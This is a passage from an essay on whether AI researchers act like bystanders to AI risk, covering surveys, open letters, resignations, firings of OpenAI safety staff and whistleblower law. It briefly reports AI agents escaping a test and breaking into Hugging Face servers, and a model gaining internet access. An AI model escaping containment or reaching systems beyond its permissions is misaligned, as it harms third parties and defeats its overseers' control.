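There are good reasons to expect AI researchers to act more readily than students in a waiting room filling with smoke. The students were strangers with no special knowledge of smoke, whereas researchers understand their technology, many of them know one another, and they can check a suspicion over months. They would also be among the victims of a catastrophe. Each of these differences has a rough counterpart in a study where people acted more readily, though no study combined them all.

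| Condition | Where people acted more readily | What AI researchers have |
|---|---|---|
| Skill that fits the task | Nurses who heard a man fall off a ladder | Skill at building AI, which only partly overlaps with skill at judging or reducing its dangers |
| A clear emergency | Women who saw an accident victim lying motionless | Deep disagreement about how serious the danger is |
| A shared identity with those at risk | Manchester United supporters who saw a man in a United shirt fall | Common humanity, but often little else in common with the people their products affect |
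| A cohesive group whose norm favours acting | Chicago students who had just spent 20 minutes getting to know each other | Close ties within some circles, whose norms differ |
| A named person responsible | Engineers whom Meta's software picked to review code | Responsibility that many teams and companies share |

### Building AI and judging its dangers

Nurses learn in their ordinary work both to recognise injuries and to treat them. AI researchers usually work on making systems more capable or more useful, which gives them some insight into how the systems fail but doesn't necessarily teach them to foresee or prevent a catastrophic failure.

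*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured the two kinds of knowledge separately in a survey of 111 people, mostly academic researchers. All of them knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 33% had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend) or knew it only by name. The figure was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of this idea, which is inconsistent with the 37% who knew at least a little about it.

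The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that this lack of knowledge affects how people assess the risk, but people may also read about a danger because they already worry about it. The vocabulary belongs to one school of thought, so a researcher who knows a great deal about biased or unreliable systems might not recognise it.

Safety researchers were much less likely than the others to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a five-point scale of agreement, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All the paper's averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, and most came from a single fellowship programme. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

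Safety researchers may be the nearest equivalent to nurses at an accident. When a safety team is present, researchers who make models more capable may leave the models' dangers to it, as swimmers may leave a rescue to a lifeguard. Whether this is sensible depends on whether the safety team has the time and authority to deal with those dangers.

Knowing how to build AI does not make people's forecasts of it stable. Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 researchers that asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. A randomly chosen group answered a nearly identical question about every task instead of every occupation, and their forecast was 44 years. The first group had already answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their dates later, but a well-founded estimate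 would not move by 77 years for that reason.

### A danger that experts dispute

Experts disagree on how dangerous AI is. According to Field, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who estimates the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

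People who volunteer such numbers may be unusual. The best-known survey of the field, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, and argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking such questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

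Researchers seem much less preoccupied with extinction when they name their own worries. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) asked people who had recently published AI papers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% of answers were about existential risk, and another 4% were about alignment or control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common. Of the 4,260 people surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey.

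These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But if most researchers took their 5% literally, more of them would presumably name extinction as their greatest worry. Some of the probabilities may be guesses made to fill in a questionnaire. Neither survey had a reliable sample of the field. About 14% of those invited answered the 2023 survey, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from only 4% of the people they e-mailed. Their data are also more than two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

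More recent evidence suggests considerable concern, at least among researchers who have thought about particular dangers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they were split on whether regulators should set "red lines". The interviewers recruited partly through their own contacts and partly from people who had written papers on self-improving AI. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so 20 in 25 is a poor guide to the field as a whole.

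*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey found 56% among experts and 17% among the public. The two surveys sampled different people, so the lower figures do not prove that opinions have changed.

Some of the conflict exists within individual researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, about twice the share among the public. A researcher who expects AI to cure diseases as well as cause disasters has a stronger reason to hesitate than the students in the smoke-filled room, who had no benefits to weigh against the danger.

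Expertise can also make a danger seem further off than it is. Yudkowsky argues that people who work for months to get an AI system to do something tend to judge future advances by how hard the work feels with present tools. He cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Such examples do not show how often experts make this mistake, and some experts who called a technology distant were right.

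Open disagreement is different from pluralistic ignorance. Testing for pluralistic ignorance would require asking AI researchers how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are. If most of them underestimated their colleagues' concern, publishing the results might partly serve as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky says is missing.

### Who the victims would be

Extinction would kill AI researchers and their families too, so they share a group with its victims. But the students in the smoke-filled room were also in danger themselves, and most of those with passive companions still did nothing. Humanity may also be too broad a group for researchers to have in mind while they work. Thinking of themselves as football fans, a broader group than supporters of one team, did not make people more likely to help the man in the plain shirt.

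Misinformation, surveillance and job losses would mostly hurt people outside the field, and would not hurt them all equally. A large majority of the researchers in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), which is based on interviews with 27 people working on AI, cites earlier research on how developers divide "us", who make technology, from "them", who use it.

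Their interviews suggest that the division can weaken when developers step out of their professional role or see the people affected. One man who worked on general-purpose AI software found it hard to disown its use in military drones when people outside work asked what he did, which fits self-categorisation theory. Another developer watched videos of garment workers whose day ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and became uneasy about a client's plan to track their movements. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. She may have been the only one who had watched the videos, so her colleagues might have felt less strongly about the plan.

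### One community or several

Haydn Belfield argued in 2020 that the AI community was organised, and that attending the same conferences had given it a coherent shared culture. Widder, Zhen and colleagues dispute this in *It's about power* (2023). They surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, about ethical concerns over their work, and interviewed 21 of them. Most interviewees were building AI of some kind, but none who worked on AI described themselves as organised or part of a wider AI culture.

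Belfield and Widder may both be right, but about different people. Only one of the 21 interviewees was working for a big technology company. Most were contractors, sold software to other businesses, or worked outside the technology industry. Prominent researchers seem to be better connected. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities. Rivals at the top of the field can evidently work together, though their junior staff may not know each other.

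The effect of close ties depends on the group's norm, and AI researchers profess a fairly cautious one. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In a survey of 475 AAAI members that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. But agreeing with a statement requires no action, and colleagues may reward something else. A university researcher told Widder and Nafus that people at conferences don't ask about ethical precautions and that "usually they just want to see your result".

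Field found that AI researchers' beliefs formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. If researchers talk mostly to people who share their outlook, they may trust one another's calm too much. Cohesiveness would then make a worried safety team more willing to act, but it would make a team of sceptics more confident that nothing is wrong.

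### Where developers place responsibility

Meta could make one engineer responsible for each code change because somebody had to approve it. But an AI product may combine academic research, free software, a model from one company and data from another, with no single person overseeing the whole. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people to learn how those in such a chain see their own responsibility. The participants, all but one of them men, worked in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

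The participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they usually thought preventing it was someone else's job. One who made general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used the pipe for gun barrels. A developer of translation software for demonstrations thought the client who put it into service was ultimately responsible. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality products for defence clients was glad to have programme managers between him and the customers.

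Others pointed to colleagues or superiors. One participant had no work time set aside for ethical questions and no instruction from superiors to consider them. Another, who studied customers' needs, said that filling in ethics assessments was not his role and that engineers often did it. He suspected, though, that someone who talked to customers would do it better.

This looks like diffusion of responsibility, but some of it may accurately describe who controls what. The inventor of a general method cannot foresee all its uses, while a client knows its own plans. But people at every stage can find a reason like this to place responsibility elsewhere. Widder and Nafus cannot show how common the attitude is from 27 interviews. They also did not compare developers who shared responsibility with developers who held it alone, so the interviews do not show that sharing it weakened anyone's sense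 of duty.

Later work examines what happens after harm has occurred. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), it can also become impossible to identify anyone who is answerable within a single organisation when several teams or levels of management share responsibility. Being answerable afterwards is different from feeling obliged to act beforehand, though Darley and Latané thought the two were connected.

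The largest AI companies may fit this picture less well. They build and release many of their own products, so their engineers can't as easily point to an unknown client. Widder and Nafus also finished their interviews before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and developers have heard much more about the dangers of AI since then.

Making someone responsible for ethics does not help much if that person has no power. In some of the companies that Widder and Nafus studied, ethics work went to contractors or other low-status staff. Elsewhere volunteers do it, and *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) warns that companies cannot rely on individual initiative for long without supporting it.

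### Builders rather than bystanders

A critic could object that AI researchers are not bystanders, because they build the technology in question and many earn their living from it. The students in the waiting room had not started the fire and had no financial interest in it.

One reply is that researchers should be quicker to act than passers-by, because they are more responsible for a dangerous system they build and can reduce the danger by changing it. Many developers do seem to feel responsible. In a 2024 survey of 421 software developers, over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). However, the survey was not limited to people who work on AI, and regretting a project is different from trying to change it.

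A counterargument is that self-interest and loyalty also hold AI builders back more than they do other bystanders. In the arousal and cost-reward model, a builder's guilt raises the cost of doing nothing, but the risk of losing a salary raises the cost of acting, and the model does not predict which will matter more. Widder and colleagues found that some engineers could act on their concerns because they had savings or no dependants, while others could not because they needed the money. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American work visas who lose a job may have to find another very quickly or leave the country.

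Some respondents found it easier to speak up where there was trust and respect, but others said a friendly boss made it harder. One said working remotely had helped because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. The engineers chose to take part in this study because they had ethical concerns, so the study cannot show how often money or loyalty keeps people quiet.

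Objecting is also harder when more would have to change. An engineer who reported a possible error in crane-safety software got a prompt investigation. Another, who worked for a payday lender, saw no point in raising his concerns because they amounted to asking the founders to close the business. An AI researcher who finds a flaw in a model is in a position like the first engineer's, while one who thinks nobody should be building such models is in a position like the second's, even at a company that supports safety research.

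In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI's abilities than researchers at the leading companies, who presumably had more money at stake. Self-interest therefore does not seem to work only by making people deny the danger. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful may be more likely to join those companies, and they can keep the job while believing that AI is dangerous. One interviewee, a startup founder, thought that many researchers worried mainly about superintelligence while their employers had to satisfy investors and show growing revenue.

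Developers also have an excuse that ordinary bystanders lack. They may think that someone else will build the system anyway, and they may well be right, since companies will pay somebody to do the work. A bystander who assumes that someone else will help is often wrong, because nobody has agreed to. One respondent to Widder and colleagues turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired another developer. He felt it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do a bad job.

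The objection applies most strongly to people who train the most advanced models. University researchers who do not work on those models are closer to being skilled bystanders because they have less to lose by speaking out, but they may find it harder to see what is happening. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If that happens, those freest to object will often depend on company employees to tell them that something is wrong.

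## What AI researchers have done about the risks they see

AI researchers have been warning the public about their own technology for years, and some have left well-paid jobs over their concerns. If skill and a shared identity make people more willing to act, there should be some sign of this in what AI researchers have done, though much depends on what counts as acting.

In their seizure experiment, Schwartz and Clausen counted reporting the emergency separately from helping the victim. An AI researcher who warns the public, signs a letter or reports wrongdoing is raising the alarm. Refusing a task or moving to safety research is closer to direct help, because it changes the work. Resigning falls in between, because a researcher who leaves can speak more freely but no longer has a say in what the company builds.

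### Open letters from 2018 to 2026

| Date | Letter | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Google staff on Project Maven | About 4,000 Google employees | End the company's work on analysing military drone footage |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Over 30,000 people | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Several hundred researchers and public figures | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
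| June 2024 | "Right to warn" letter | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Let employees criticise their companies without retaliation |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Over 100,000 people | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and the public supports it |
| February 2026 | Military-use letter | Over 450 staff of Google and OpenAI | Refuse to allow mass surveillance at home or killing without human oversight |
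| July 2026 | Pacing letter | Over 1,300 staff of AI companies | Develop ways to slow AI development, in case they are needed |

The Google protest had the clearest result. The signatories were about 5% of the workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company. About a dozen employees resigned, and nine engineers reportedly refused to build a security tool that Google needed for military contracts. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew the Maven contract and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protesters had asked their own employer to end one project, which it could do alone. But Palantir later took on work for Maven, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

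Nothing comparable followed the letters of 2023. No leading company announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, launched a rival AI company that year. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, which called for no specific action from them, and kept building stronger models. Far more people signed the October 2025 statement, but most were members of the public, so the total is weak evidence about researchers.

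The 13 people who signed the "right to warn" letter probably took a bigger risk, and six stayed anonymous. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI used very restrictive agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it. Departing staff had a lot to lose because much of their pay was in company shares. OpenAI dropped those terms after the report.

In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to stand with Anthropic, which was refusing to let the US military use its models for certain purposes. Engadget counted almost 400 signatures from Google, about 0.2% of the nearly 200,000 people that Axios says Alphabet employed. That is far below the 5% who signed in 2018, though the count dates from the letter's first days. About half the signatories withheld their names.

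### The pacing letter of July 2026

In the joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), people who work at competing AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, and Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

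In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi reproduces an early count by Andrew Trask, who divided each lab's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. By this measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The share at OpenAI later rose to nearly 4%, if Korbak, Wang and Balesni's figure of 394 signatories in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is right.

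These percentages cover all employees, including recruiters and sales staff, so the share of researchers who signed could be much higher. The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because Trask seems to have counted people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business, who are on the list of names in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

Anthropic is the smallest of the three organisations and had the highest share of signatories, which is consistent with the bystander effect. But the shares at OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ even though the two have almost the same number of employees. Anthropic has also long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, which probably attracts worried people, and its chief executive signed. Three organisations are too few to separate the effect of size from these other influences.

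A far larger share of OpenAI's staff acted together in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Their jobs and the value of their shares were in danger, and anyone who did not sign would have stood out. Employees can evidently overcome any reluctance to go first when the threat is immediate and most of their colleagues want the same thing.

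Signing the pacing letter was relatively safe, because both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories signed anonymously. Some of them may have signed before they knew their employer's position, or been more worried about strangers online than about their managers.

The letter may have reduced pluralistic ignorance. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. An engineer who had kept quiet about her worries could now see that hundreds of colleagues, and perhaps her own boss, shared at least some of them. Paul Berg's letter on recombinant DNA had also shown biologists that colleagues shared their worries, but it included a request to stop particular experiments.

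Cautious wording attracts more signatories, but colleagues then learn less from each signature about how worried the signer is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". In his view, experts disagree over whether the chance that AI will destroy civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%, yet the letter opens with the remark that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". thezvi agrees that the wording was vague but thinks it had to be to get so many prominent people to sign.

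### Why a slowdown differs from a rescue

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that see a possible need to slow down but feel that none of them can do it alone. This differs from the bystander effect. A drowning man may need only one rescuer, so each person who dives in makes the next less necessary. But each company that joins a slowdown makes joining more worthwhile for the others, because they have fewer rivals to fall behind.

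Diffusion of responsibility could keep an engineer from reporting a fault, since one report may be enough. It is a weaker explanation for why a company keeps training its next model while its competitors do the same. The company may feel fully responsible and still believe that stopping would only give the lead to a more careless competitor.

This also makes the request for government help harder to interpret. The developers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed usually placed responsibility for harm elsewhere, and a chief scientist who asks the US government to arrange a slowdown may be doing the same. But governments are better able than a single company to make rivals slow down together, so the request could be sincere and sensible.

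### Resignations and public warnings

Jacob Coxon is listed among the first-day signatories of the pacing letter. Six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon says that OpenAI's staff have not grasped what is at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were trapped in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so an employee who left then may have given up a lot of money.

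Two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. If Marks is right, the people with the most power to change the work keep building AI even though they are the most concerned about the danger.

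*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached over 100 million people overnight. According to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), public attention to the risks of AI then surged, and heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with Coxon, introduced a bill that month to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but Congress has not passed it. OpenAI had begun training a model on 28 August that it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one.

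David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also left the company in October 2026. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). Trial and error is a poor method when the first serious error could be irreversible.

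Some of the strongest warnings come from researchers who no longer work for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. According to Forbes Australia, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, told the same audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

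Other prominent researchers have argued against such warnings. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng publicly opposed the 2023 pause letter. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors criticised it for a different reason, arguing that its hypothetical future dangers distracted from harm that AI companies were already causing. Researchers who do nothing about a danger have not failed as bystanders if they don't believe in it or are busy with another one.

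There are probably more refusals than the public record shows. An engineer who asks for a different project or a researcher who moves to a safety team leaves no trace outside the company. Open letters and public resignations are easy to count, so they may give a misleading picture of how researchers usually respond.

### Three people whom OpenAI fired

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. OpenAI later dismissed both researchers, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

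OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told reporters that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this and say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

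In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. OpenAI has not published its detailed reasons, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

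The dismissals' effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, because conduct that seemed normal one month led to dismissal the next. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the fear. But staff who cannot tell which conduct led to the three dismissals have a reason to be careful about anything that might have, including talking to outside evaluators.

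Korbak's case also suggests that naming one person may not always be enough to get something done. In Meta's code-review experiment, the named engineer had a routine task and little to fear. A named contact for outside investigators handles information that may embarrass the company, so that person also needs clear rules about what to share and protection for following them.

### Legal protection for people who speak up

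California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects whistleblowers at AI companies. These protections cover employees who work on risk assessment, safety management or incident response, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). The law's other main provisions require certain developers to publish a safety framework, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

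The law applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done this, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though other companies may have since.

Critics were disappointed by the law's narrow scope, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that several early supporters regretted the limits in the final version. The law protects covered employees only if they report that a company has violated it, or if they report a problem that has already caused injury or death or could lead to more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Many insiders who have spoken out in the past would have had no protection, either because of their jobs or because they noticed a problem early.

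Legal protection also depends on who receives the disclosure. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so conversations with METR would probably not qualify, whatever OpenAI's reasons were for dismissing Korbak.

Protecting only safety staff could also reinforce diffusion of responsibility. An engineer who trains models may notice a problem before the safety team does, but the law gives her reason to think that reporting catastrophic risks is the safety team's job. Wider protection would make it harder for her to conclude that someone else should report the problem.

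The best-known early accusation under SB 53 came from a watchdog group outside the industry, which said in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, but in August, after the Hugging Face incident, the company asked California to strengthen it. Goryachev describes proposals to monitor models during training and tighten cybersecurity, neither of which would widen the protection for whistleblowers.

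### Rules about who has to act

Some companies have also changed their procedures to rely less on individual courage. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and before its public release.

Normally, a danger continues if nobody acts, but if a model cannot move forward without a required review, inaction holds it back. The halt system still requires somebody to notice a problem and give the order, so it depends on who has that authority and whether they expect their managers to support them. Reviews can also fail, because a reviewer under commercial pressure may approve a model too easily.

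Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and the deadline has not yet passed. Safety teams give worried employees a team to report concerns to, but everyone else may leave the dangers for that team to handle. Naming a person to answer each concern would reduce that risk, though the person would also need the power to delay a project.

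Companies can also drop voluntary commitments. Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). But companies sometimes pause on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. An eleven-day pause sets a company back much less than an open-ended one, so it is little evidence of whether a company would accept falling behind its rivals.

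### Early warnings or cheap signatures

On a favourable reading, expertise has made AI researchers quicker to act than the public. They warned of extinction years before Coxon's posts made the subject front-page news, and over 1,300 of them have asked for a way to slow the industry that pays them. But surveys have found the public warier of AI than the people who build it, so the public may have been slower to act because it had fewer ways to do so.

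A more sceptical reading is that signing a letter requires little sacrifice and mostly leaves the work unchanged. Nobody who signed the pacing letter had to stop what they were doing, and their companies kept training stronger models. But signing does not always replace stronger action, as Coxon's resignation shows. It might even make such action easier, because an employee who has already declared a concern has less to hide.

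We can't decide between these readings without knowing how many researchers saw a danger and did nothing. About 4% of the staff in Trask's count had signed. If 10% of staff thought a slowdown might become necessary, two in five of them signed, but if 80% thought so, only one in 20 did. The surveys of doctors avoided this problem by first asking who had known of a dangerous colleague.

A comparison group is also necessary, such as other well-paid professionals who have similar worries about their own industry, but even that comparison would not show whether the presence of colleagues holds AI researchers back. A company or a campaign could test this by inviting employees at random to sign a letter, telling some that many colleagues had received the same invitation and others that few had. If people in the first group signed less often, diffusion of responsibility would be a plausible reason.

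Even a good experiment would not show how much action the danger calls for. Darley and Latané knew their students should respond to the seizure, because they had scripted it. If Christiano is right about the next three years, most AI researchers are doing far too little, and asking for the option of a slowdown is a weak response, but if LeCun is right that the risk of extinction is effectively zero, those who ignored the warnings judged better.
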